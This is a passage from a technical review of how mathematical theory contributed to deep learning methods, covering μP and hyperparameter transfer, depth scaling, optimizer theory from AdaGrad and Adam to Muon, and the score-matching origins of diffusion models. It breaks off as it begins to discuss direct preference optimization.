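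In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) called the kernel's inability to learn features a "fatal weakness" in a model of practical networks. They tested the kernel on Word2Vec, an early method that gives each word a vector so that similar words end up close together. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random. In wide networks that could learn features, the vectors for cities separated from those for states.

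### How output scaling restores feature learning

The features of very wide networks barely change in training because of how the output is scaled, not because of the width itself. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that almost any model becomes linear in its parameters if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number. Small changes to the weights then have large effects on the output, so the model can fit its data while the weights barely move. They called this lazy training. Very wide networks train this way because the usual scaling factor of 1/√n, where n is the width, is too large for the features to change much.

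Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved, which is called lazy training. Chizat and colleagues also found that convolutional networks became less accurate as they made training lazier, eventually doing no better than some classical linear methods. They concluded that lazy training was unlikely to explain deep learning's successes.

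Setting s to 1/n fixes the problem in the tiny network. Raising the output by 1 now takes changes of uᵢ/2 and vᵢ/2, so the hidden layer changes substantially at any width. The output starts close to zero, though, and the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n.

Several groups had analysed networks with one hidden layer in this way by 2018. Yang and Hu extended the idea to deep networks by considering a family of scalings in which each layer's multiplier, each layer's initial variance and the learning rate are all powers of the width. As the width grows, some of these scalings make the network diverge, and others prevent it from learning anything. Yang and Hu proved that each of the rest has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The standard scaling, the default in common software, has a kernel limit when its learning rate is low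 enough to be stable. Yang and Hu stress that finite networks with the standard scaling do learn features, but the result suggested that this scaling would get worse as models got wider. They proposed the scaling that lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging, and named it the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

### The rules of μP

The tiny network also shows why one learning rate can't suit every layer. In the standard scaling there is no factor s, the u's have variance 1 and the v's have variance 1/n. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 turns vᵢ into vᵢ + θuᵢ and uᵢ into uᵢ + θvᵢ, where θ is now a single number that depends on the error. The new output contains the term

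θ × (u₁² + … + uₙ²) ≈ θn

At a width of 1,000, a step meant to make a modest correction makes one a thousand times too large. Lowering the learning rate to 1/1,000 solves that problem, but uᵢ then moves by only θvᵢ/1,000, or about 0.00003θ, so the first layer practically stops learning. μP gives the v's a variance of 1/n² and a learning rate proportional to 1/n, and gives the u's a learning rate proportional to n, so both layers contribute usefully at every width.

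These rates are for plain gradient descent. Language models usually use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradients, so the size of each weight's change depends mainly on the learning rate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, derived the corresponding rules for Adam:

| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
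|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | fixed | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | fixed | 1/n |

The learning rate for hidden weights scales as 1/n because updates add up differently from the random initial weights. The initial weights are independent of the inputs, so n of them produce a total that grows as √n. Gradient descent computes the updates from the inputs, so they tend to line up with similar inputs later, and n of them can produce a total that grows as n. An engineer who widens a network from 256 to 4,096 would therefore divide the hidden and output learning rates by 16 and leave the input rate unchanged.

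The same reasoning changes the transformer's attention formula, which divides the dot product of queries and keys by √d_k. That scaling assumes queries and keys are independent, but training makes them correlated, so their dot product can grow in proportion to d_k. μP therefore divides by d_k instead.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

If the rules capture everything that depends on width, the best values for the remaining settings should be the same at every width. One could then tune a small model, using less compute, and copy its settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues first showed that this fails with the standard scaling. In a simple image classifier, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. With μP, it stayed about the same.

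In its cleanest test, "Tensor Programs V" compared two ways of choosing settings for a translation model with 40 million parameters, using the same compute for each. One tried five random combinations on the model itself. The other tried 64 on a version with 4 million parameters and copied the best one to the full model. Over 25 repetitions of each search, the median score was 35.33 BLEU with copying and 35.00 with direct tuning. Copying was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27 compared with 33.62, a larger gap than at the median. Training diverged when settings were copied between models that used the standard scaling instead of the paper's theory-derived scaling.

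To choose settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, they tuned a model with 13 million parameters. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the resulting settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 with settings that others had published.

The largest test was on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The small model had the same number of layers but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, so it had about 40 million parameters. Tuning it took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model then reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings, and its scores on a set of language tasks were comparable to those of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, reducing the loss that much would otherwise take about 65%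 more compute.

Some of this improvement may not have come from μP. By mistake, the new run with the original settings used a different way of encoding positions in attention. The μP model also used 32-bit numbers, because it kept diverging with the 16-bit numbers of the original. Yang and colleagues disclosed both problems but did not have the resources to repeat the comparison. The experiment is good evidence that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work well, but much weaker evidence of how much better they are than the original settings.

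### Why does transfer work, and is μP special?

The theorems behind μP concern what happens as the width goes to infinity with the amount of training held fixed, so they give no guarantee at a width of 256. Yang and colleagues pointed out that transfer is useful only if the small model's loss is still far from the limit, since otherwise there would be no point in training the large model. Yet its best learning rate must already be close to the large model's. They called this a "theoretical puzzle" and left it open. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few summary statistics of training settle quickly as width grows, and that these roughly determine the best settings.

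Yang and colleagues found that transferring settings generally worked in language models above certain minimums, including a width of about 256 and 5,000 training steps. The evidence for transfer between different batch sizes and training lengths was purely experimental. Dropout and other settings that control overfitting did not transfer well, because their best values also depend on the amount of data.

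They also argued that μP should be the only scaling that allows transfer across width, but this turned out to be wrong. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained tens of thousands of transformers with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They compared μP with three other scalings, including the standard one and the one named after the neural tangent kernel, and derived separate learning-rate rules for the layers in each. With those rules and Adam, settings transferred well in three of the four, including the standard scaling, and nearly as well in the fourth. These were the losses of the largest models:

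| Scaling | One learning rate for all layers | Separate rates by layer | Separate rates and tuned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| Neural tangent | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.630 | 2.633 |

The tuned constants are extra multipliers for the input, hidden and output learning rates, which Everett and colleagues chose on a smaller model and reused at every size. With these constants, a standard model with 15.3 billion parameters beat the μP model with 26.8 billion. The standard scaling also did better when the two were compared on equal terms. Everett and colleagues argue that the 2022 experiments favoured μP by comparing the equivalent of μP's last column (2.599) with the standard scaling's first (2.625).

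The argument that standard networks can't learn features in the limit relies on an assumption that failed, which is that changes in the last hidden layer line up strongly with the initial output weights. Everett and colleagues dropped this assumption, and all four scalings could then learn features in theory, given suitable learning rates. When they measured the alignment between weights and signals during training, it was usually partial and kept changing.

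This undermines the claim that μP is unique, but it does much less to undermine the theory of wide networks. The best-performing rule for the standard scaling keeps the input learning rate fixed and makes the hidden and output rates proportional to 1/n, exactly as μP does for Adam. The main difference from μP is that the output weights start larger. Giving each layer the right learning rate seems to matter most, and Everett and colleagues derived those rates from the same kind of calculation.

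μP also does well on the question of what would have happened without the theory. The mathematics existed before the method, and people trained models differently because of it. Engineers could have fitted a formula for how the best learning rate falls with width, but as long as they used one rate for every layer, the fit would not have shown them that the layers needed different ones. Some researchers did reach similar rules with a more empirical approach, by normalizing the layers' outputs and learning rates, so trial and error might have got there eventually.

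### Deeper models needed another rule

μP deals with width, but larger models usually have more layers too. Yang and colleagues had some success in transferring settings across depth, though the best size for the initial weights did not transfer well. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, studied a further rule for residual networks with L layers, which multiplies what each block adds:

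new vector = old vector + L^(−α) × (output of the block)

Theory had narrowed α to between 0.5 and 1 but had not settled on a value. Greg Yang and others argued in 2023 that settings could not truly transfer across depth for any α, and that 0.5 worked best in practice. Other theorists had found advantages in α = 1.

Dey and colleagues tested α = 1 and α = 0.5. The best learning rate stayed about the same from 2 layers to 128 with α = 1, but not with α = 0.5. They named the α = 1 version CompleteP. For models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less compute at the best shape, and with 34.4% less in a very deep model of 179 layers. With α = 0.5, training took about 20% more compute than μP at the best shape.

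They explain the difference as another form of laziness. With α = 0.5, the weights in each block can change by only about 1/√L, or a tenth in a network of L = 100 layers, without making the total change too large. If a block contains two layers of weights and both change by a tenth, the extra effect of changing both together is only about a tenth as large as the effect of changing either alone. Each block therefore becomes more nearly linear in its own weights as the network gets deeper. With α = 1, the allowed change doesn't shrink with depth, so blocks don't become more linear in this way. The argument is heuristic and doesn't prove that α = 1 is best, and Simon and colleagues still consider it unclear which of the two limits matters more.

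Better scaling also changed a conclusion about how wide a model should be for its depth. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best width was around 100 times the number of layers, and many later models kept roughly that ratio. But Kaplan and colleagues had used the standard scaling, which put their deep models at a disadvantage. With CompleteP, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a ratio of only about 12 had a loss within 1% of the best, while with μP the ratio had to be at least 39 to achieve this. Narrow, deep models can suit hardware with little memory, because it can load one layer at a time.

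CompleteP's savings over μP amount to compute-equivalent gains of about 1.13-fold at the best shape and 1.5-fold in the deepest model. These gains are worthwhile, but tiny next to the one Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The CompleteP figures also don't include the compute a developer saves by not having to tune the large model.

### Who uses it?

The clearest disclosures come from outside the best-known American labs. Cerebras, a company that makes AI chips, led the work on CompleteP, ran the experiments on its own machines and released code. In 2025 its researchers said they planned to use the method to train large, state-of-the-art language models. The same year, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi reported using a customized version of μP for its Falcon-H1 models.

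Meta announced a related technique, MetaP, with its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta says MetaP sets the learning rate for each layer and the scale of the initial weights, and that the chosen settings transfer across width, depth, batch size and the amount of training data. Meta did not publish the formulas, so outsiders can't tell how much of MetaP comes from μP.

Few developers describe how they set learning rates in this much detail, and using one rate for every layer may still be common. In 2024 Everett and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, called this the "overwhelmingly dominant paradigm in practice".

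## Did theory give the field its optimizers?

μP sets learning rates, but it takes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, as given. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam, the standard choice for most of the past decade, divides each slope by a running estimate of how large that weight's slopes usually are. Muon, which several leading Chinese labs now use, works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Both go back to theorems about a simpler kind of problem than training a neural network.

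### From regret bounds to AdaGrad

In online convex optimization, an algorithm picks a point x_t, then learns a convex loss function f_t (one shaped like a bowl or a straight line) and pays f_t(x_t). It does this again and again with new functions. Its regret after T rounds is how much more it has paid than the best single point would have:

R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ f_t(x)

Training is a little like online learning, because each batch of examples gives a slightly different loss. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

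For a single weight that starts at a distance D from the best point, gradient descent with learning rate η has a regret of at most

D²/(2η) + (η/2) × (sum of the squared slopes)

The first term is large if the steps are too small, and the second if they are too big. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best learning rate, D/√(sum of the squared slopes). John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer used bounds of this kind to design AdaGrad in 2011. It gives every weight its own rate, based on the slopes so far:

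new w = old w − α × g_t / √(g₁² + … + g_t²)

Here g_t is the slope at step t and α is an overall learning rate. Suppose one weight belongs to a word that appears in every batch and another to a word that appears in one in 100, and the slope is 1 whenever the word appears. After 10,000 steps the two square roots are 100 and 10, so the rare word's weight takes steps ten times as large. The theory predicts that this helps most when slopes are usually zero. Kingma and Ba (2014) confirmed this prediction in *Adam* with a simple classifier of film reviews, where AdaGrad beat a standard form of gradient descent by a large margin.

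AdaGrad's mathematics came first and determined the method, which divides each parameter's learning rate by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. But that sum can only grow, so the learning rate keeps shrinking. In deep networks, where most gradients are not zero, this can slow learning too early.

### Adam

Geoffrey Hinton's fix, RMSProp, replaced the sum with a running average that gradually forgets old slopes. It appeared in 2012 in the slides of an online course, without a theorem, and Hinton never published it as a paper. Kingma and Ba combined it with momentum, which averages the slopes themselves, and called the result Adam:

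m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

new w = old w − α × m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

"Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" suggests β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If all the slopes become 1,000 times larger, m and √v do too, so the step stays the same. A weight with a steady slope therefore moves by about α per step, whether the slope is 0.001 or 10. A weight whose slope keeps changing sign moves much less, because m averages out to nearly zero.

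The hats mark a correction that Kingma and Ba derived. Both averages start at zero, so after one step v is only 0.001g², and its square root is about 0.03 times the slope. Without a correction, RMSProp with this β₂ would make its first step about 32 times too large. On average v_t is too small by a factor of 1 − β₂ᵗ, so Adam divides by that factor and corrects m the same way. In their experiments, training often diverged without the correction when β₂ was close to 1.

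Kingma and Ba also gave a proof that Adam's regret on convex problems grows no faster than √T. They acknowledged that the proof doesn't apply to neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, and relied on experiments for those. The proof turned out to be wrong even for convex problems.

### A counterexample that changed little

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019, first presented in 2018) found the mistake and built a counterexample in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*. In the counterexample, the optimizer adjusts a number x between −1 and 1, and the loss cycles through Cx, −x and −x, with C greater than 2. The three losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1.

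Reddi and colleagues set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²). With C = 3, β₂ is 0.1, and v settles into a cycle of about 8.2, 1.7 and 1.1. The table gives the resulting moves as multiples of the learning rate. AMSGrad is the variant of Adam they proposed as a remedy.

| Loss | Slope | Gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | −3 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −x | −1 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
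| −x | −1 | +1 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Whole cycle | | −1 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

Adam divides the large slope by nearly its own size, so its one step in the right direction is too small to offset two steps in the wrong direction. Adam therefore drifts to x = +1, the worst point available, where its regret grows by 2C − 4 every cycle.

The faulty proof assumed that a weight's effective learning rate never goes up. That is true of AdaGrad, whose sum only grows, but Adam's v can fall again after a large slope, which raises the rate. AMSGrad makes the assumption true by dividing by the square root of the largest v so far.

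With the default β₂ of 0.999, v hardly changes during a cycle, and Adam moves in the right direction in this example. But Reddi and colleagues proved that whenever β₁ is below √β₂, Adam fails on some other sequence, in which a large slope turns up more rarely. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) removed that condition in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, showing that for any β₁ and β₂, Adam fails on a cycle of slopes c, −1 and −1, with c only slightly above 2.

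AMSGrad did better than Adam in Reddi and colleagues' tests on small image classifiers. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found and repaired a mistake in AMSGrad's proof too. Even with a valid proof, AMSGrad didn't displace Adam. Heilman and Mohanty list the training settings for BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. All four models used Adam or AdamW, a variant that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, and all four had β₁ below √β₂, the range in which the 2018 theorem applies.

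Adam spread for several years with a false guarantee, and it remained popular after a rival with a better guarantee appeared. The proof can't have been what made Adam work, and it probably wasn't the main reason people used Adam. Theory still contributed a lot to Adam through the square root of squared slopes, which Adam took from AdaGrad.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* why the counterexample causes so little trouble. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ before looking for a problem on which Adam fails, whereas engineers tune these settings to the problem they have. For a fixed problem, under fairly mild assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam gets to or near a point where the gradient is zero, as long as β₂ is high enough and β₁ is below √β₂. The threshold for β₂ is higher when batches are smaller, so they advise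 raising β₂ for small batches. Experiments with language models support this advice, but it came after Adam had been the default for years.

### The edge of stability

Theory also included standard advice on the learning rate. Gradient descent on a parabola, such as the earlier loss (w − 3)², moves away from the minimum if the learning rate η is too high, meaning that the curvature exceeds 2/η. With many weights, this limit applies to the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, which researchers call the sharpness. If the sharpness stays below 2/η, a classical theorem guarantees that every step lowers the loss. An engineer following this advice would estimate the sharpness and choose a learning rate small enough to keep 2/η above it.

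In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured how sharpness changes during training. They used the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/0.01 = 200 and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss began to jump up and down, but it kept falling over longer periods. When they lowered the learning rate to 2/300, the sharpness rose again to the new limit of 300. They found the same pattern across many architectures and learning rates.

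The classical advice treats the curvature as fixed, but in practice it adapts to the learning rate. Following the advice also slows training. In one comparison, a learning rate small enough to stay below the stability limit needed 3,700 steps, while a larger one needed 1,000. When an image network was trained with extremely small steps, its curvature, measured as sharpness, rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a learning rate that was barely safe at the start would have been about 350 times too large at the peak.

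A loss with two parameters shows why training doesn't blow up:

L(x, s) = ½sx² − as

The curvature in the x direction is s. The term −as, with a > 0, stands for the rest of the network's loss and steadily pushes s upwards. Gradient descent gives

new x = (1 − ηs)x, and new s = s + η(a − x²/2)

If η = 0.01, the limit is 200. While x is small, s rises. At s = 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x changes sign and grows in size. Once x²/2 exceeds a, s falls, according to the second equation. At s = 190 the multiplier is −0.9, so the swings in x shrink and s eventually rises again.

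Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that real networks have the same feedback. The classical analysis approximates the loss by a parabola, which has fixed curvature. Damian and colleagues added the next term, which describes how the curvature changes, and found that swinging along the sharpest direction pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Their equations closely predicted the loss and sharpness of real networks. They assumed that training pushes the sharpness up. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have proved this for networks without activation functions, but still can't explain it quantitatively for realistic ones.

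In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues averaged out the swings in the weights and derived equations for their smoothed path. The equations accurately predicted long stretches of training for gradient descent and RMSProp. The researchers found that RMSProp adjusts its steps to the local curvature and also drifts towards regions where it can take larger steps. AdaGrad's regret bound doesn't account for this second effect, so such optimizers may work partly because of something their inventors never planned. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, which hardly anyone uses in practice. With small batches, the sharpness still depends on the learning rate and batch size, but it doesn't settle at 2/η.

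These accounts begin with training already close to the limit. In *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, Litman (2026) asks why training should get there from any starting point. The drop in loss at each step equals the squared length of the step times (2/η − curvature along the step)/2, and the total drop is finite. If the weights keep moving enough that the sum of the squared lengths grows without bound, the average curvature along the steps has to approach 2/η. The argument doesn't explain why the weights keep moving, and a run with a small enough learning rate can settle down without reaching the limit.

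So far this research has done more to explain training than to change it. A related theory of the learning rate has led to more direct advice. Engineers had a rule of thumb that doubling the batch size allows doubling the learning rate, and theorists later explained it by modelling the noise in the gradients. Simon and colleagues note that extending the argument to optimizers like Adam gives a different rule, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs only twice the learning rate.

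### Shampoo and Muon

Adam treats a layer's weights as a list of unrelated numbers, though they form a matrix that acts on a vector. In 2018 Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer (one of AdaGrad's inventors) published Shampoo, which extends AdaGrad's idea to matrices and also came with a regret bound. If G is the matrix of slopes, Shampoo adds up GGᵀ and GᵀG over time and uses the sums to rescale G from the left and right.

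Any matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ. U and V only rotate or reflect vectors, and the numbers in Σ, called singular values, are the factors by which G stretches vectors along particular directions. If Shampoo uses only the current G, its rescaling cancels Σ and leaves UVᵀ, whose singular values are all 1.

In 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse developed another argument that leads to the same update. Suppose a change to the weights may stretch no vector by more than a factor of 1, which limits how much it can disturb the layer's output. The update is then the allowed change that lowers the loss fastest. For G = diag(10, 0.1), a matrix with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the best diagonal change has entries −a and −b that make 10a + 0.1b as large as possible while neither a nor b is above 1. The answer is a = b = 1, so the identity matrix replaces G in the update.

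Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets the singular values of the momentum matrix to roughly 1. Adam can get a similar result when the matrix is diagonal, but not in general. For example, the matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) has singular values 10 and 0.1. Adam's first step would divide each entry by its absolute value and produce a matrix of ones, with singular values 2 and 0, so the weaker direction disappears. Muon would give roughly the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1.

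Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow. Muon instead divides the matrix by its overall size and applies a polynomial five times, which changes each singular value s into

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

For singular values of 10 and 0.1, the scaled values are about 1 and 0.01, and after five rounds both are about 0.70. They needn't be exactly 1, because the learning rate can compensate for a common factor. Each round of the polynomial more than triples very small values, but five rounds multiply them by at most about 485, so anything much smaller than 0.001 is still too small at the end. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) finds that in some late layers the singular values shrink quickly as models grow, so the largest models may need more rounds or better coefficients.

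*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traces Muon back through this theory to Shampoo. The derivation therefore came before the benchmark result, although Muon got its reputation from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. Tuning Adam's settings would not have produced this update, so theory deserves real credit for it.

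Most theorems about Muon came after the optimizer. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) studies a simple memory task in which some items are much rarer than others. In one version, Muon's loss falls roughly as 1/T² after T steps, while gradient descent's falls no faster than about 1/√T. This fits the intuition that Muon keeps strong directions from dominating weak ones, but the task is far simpler than language modelling. Muon has no general guarantee either. When there is only one parameter to train, it follows the sign of the momentum, and Heilman and Mohanty show that it also fails on their counterexample.

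### How much faster is Muon?

In 2025 researchers at Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. They had added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates to make Muon work in large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), they then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a much smaller saving, 10 to 15% of the tokens.

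Papers on at least half a dozen other optimizers had also claimed twofold speedups over AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that many such comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Many of the papers had borrowed their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and for a model with 100 million parameters, correcting just the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and with one to eight times the amount of data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon was about 1.3 times as fast for the smallest models and about 1.1 times as fast for the largest models with the most data. Moonshot's comparison had covered only the recommended amount of data. With eight times as much, two other matrix-based optimizers overtook Muon. Comparing optimizers partway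 through training could also give the wrong winner, because their ranking often changed as the learning rate fell.

These results support the theory behind Muon better than they support the claim of a twofold speedup. For models under about half a billion parameters, every optimizer that treated weights as matrices beat every one that treated them as separate numbers. The second group included Lion, which researchers had found by an automated search through possible update rules. With proper tuning, Lion was about as fast as AdamW.

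Wen and colleagues' largest model was tiny by current standards, so the advantage may not keep shrinking in the same way. Developers of much larger models have switched to Muon anyway. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. These developers could have stayed with AdamW, so their choice is decent evidence that Muon helps at scale, though it doesn't show how much. Muon also needs less memory, since it stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two. Developers typically still use AdamW for the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

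In October 2026, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 matched pairs trained on the same data. Measured by training time, AdamW won on language, because the standard Muon code spent more than half of that time on the optimizer. Wen and colleagues put the extra computation at under 10% with a good implementation, so this is mostly a software problem. Muon's performance also suffered more than AdamW's when the settings were picked at random. Even a twofold gain from the optimizer would be modest next to the total gain, and Gundlach and colleagues' ablations found a gain of less than twofold.

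The tuning problem has since come up in comparisons between versions of Muon. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposed reducing Muon's weight decay along with the learning rate, and reported substantially faster training. Xin (2026) repeated the comparison in *Tune the Baseline First*, with much smaller models. When both versions used the same settings, the old one needed 1.52 times as much compute as the new one. After Xin tuned each separately, it needed only 1.03 times as much, though the gap seemed to grow with model size.

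## Which model types and training objectives began as mathematics?

The theory behind AdaGrad and Muon led to new ways of updating a network's weights. In a few other cases, mathematics led to a new loss or a new type of model. Diffusion models, which many image and video generators use, are the strongest example. Direct preference optimization, a way of training language models on human preferences, and state-space models, an alternative to attention, also began as mathematical derivations.

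### Score matching

An image generator has to represent which images are likely. A network can easily give every image x a positive number q(x), but turning these numbers into probabilities means dividing by Z, their total over all possible images. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey.

*Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) showed how to avoid calculating Z by working with the score, which is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x. For an image, the score is the direction of change that makes the image more probable fastest. Since log p(x) = log q(x) − log Z and Z is the same for every image, Z has no effect on the score.

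He proposed fitting a model by making its score as close as possible to the score of the data. Nobody knows the score of the data, but he proved that integration by parts removes it from the calculation. For a single number x and a model with score ψ(x), what remains, apart from a constant, is

average over the data of [ψ′(x) + ½ψ(x)²]

Suppose the data are 2 and 6 and the model is a bell curve with mean 4 and unknown variance v. Its score is −(x − 4)/v, so the loss is −1/v + 2/v². The loss is smallest at v = 4, which is the variance of the data.

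Hyvärinen wanted to fit statistical models, and his largest example used image patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Computing ψ′ in a big network is slow because it takes a separate derivative for every pixel. Pascal Vincent showed in 2011 that a network can learn the score by being trained to remove noise instead. If each noisy image is the original plus s × ε, where ε is random noise with variance 1, then the best possible guess of ε, divided by −s, is exactly the score of the noisy images.

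### Diffusion models

The other source of diffusion models was physics. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) proposed adding a little noise to data many times, until its structure is destroyed, and training a network to reverse each step. The steps need to be small because a very noisy image could have come from a cat or a car, so a network that removed all the noise at once would have to choose among very different originals. When a step adds only a little noise, the previous image must have been close to the current one. Given the current image, the distribution of possible previous images is then nearly a bell curve, so the network only has to estimate a mean and a variance.

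They derived a lower bound on the probability that such a model assigns to the data, and trained the model to raise that bound. The method worked on handwritten digits and small photographs, but for several years nobody got high-quality images this way. Meanwhile, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon developed the score approach in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019). They estimated scores at several noise levels and generated images by repeatedly moving along the score and adding noise. Their images were comparable to those from the best rival methods.

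Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, connected the two approaches. Step t of their noising process shrinks the image slightly and adds noise with variance β_t. Many small bell-curve steps add up to one large one, so the noisy image after t steps is

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

where x₀ is the original image, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps. They used 1,000 steps, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. After 500 steps, x_t is about 0.28 times the original plus 0.96 times the noise. After 1,000 steps, the original's share is below 0.01. The formula makes training cheap, because one can jump straight to any step.

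The derivation gives a separate loss for each step. Ho and colleagues showed that, if the network ε_θ predicts the noise, this loss is

weight_t × |ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)|², with weight_t = β_t² / (2σ_t²(1 − β_t)(1 − ᾱ_t))

where σ_t² is the variance of the noise added back when generating. With σ_t² = β_t, one of the two settings they tried, the weight at step 2 is about 50 times the weight at step 500. They then dropped the weights and trained on

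average of |ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)|²

because the images were better. On CIFAR-10, this improved the FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better). The bound that the theory told them to optimize got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value. They found that more than half of those bits described details too small to see. Removing the weights shifted the network's effort away from nearly clean images and towards the harder ones.

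Ho and colleagues based other choices on experiment too. Predicting the noise was no better than predicting the mean of the previous image when they used the derived weights, but it was much better without them. Letting the network learn the variances made training unstable. They described their design as "justified by simplicity and empirical results".

### What the continuous version added

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, let the number of steps go to infinity. Adding noise then follows a stochastic differential equation,

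dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

where f is a steady drift, dw is a tiny random kick and g sets its size. By a theorem that Brian Anderson published in 1982, the process run backwards in time follows

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² × score of the noisy data at time t] dt + g(t) dw

The designer chooses f and g, so the score is the only unknown, and a network trained to remove noise estimates it. The methods of Song and Ermon and of Ho and colleagues turned out to approximate two such equations.

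This was useful because numerical analysts already had good ways to solve differential equations. Song and colleagues also derived an equation without random kicks that gives the same distribution of images at every moment. Solving this equation with a standard solver cut the number of network runs by over 90% without visibly harming the images. Another new procedure alternated solver steps with corrections based on the score. With the same amount of computation, it lowered the FID from 4.88 to 3.62 for the 2019 type of model, but only from 3.24 to 3.21 for the 2020 type.

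Trial and error was still important. Changes to the network's architecture improved the 2020 model's FID from 3.17 to 2.78, training in continuous time lowered it to 2.55, and a deeper network lowered it to 2.41. One family of equations tended to give better images and another gave better probabilities, so Song and colleagues advised practitioners to try several.

Diffusion models are a strong case for crediting theory, because the mathematics came first and led people to build something new. Networks that removed noise already existed, and someone might have tried running one repeatedly without the derivation, but they would have had little reason to add noise back between steps or to expect the results to follow the distribution of real images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists uses in images, video, protein design,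 new materials and weather forecasting. Some newer image generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3, use a close relative called flow matching, which trains the network to move along a simpler path between noise and data.

### Direct preference optimization

After pre-training, developers often ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. The standard method had two stages. Developers first trained a reward model, a network that gives a score r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x, assuming that

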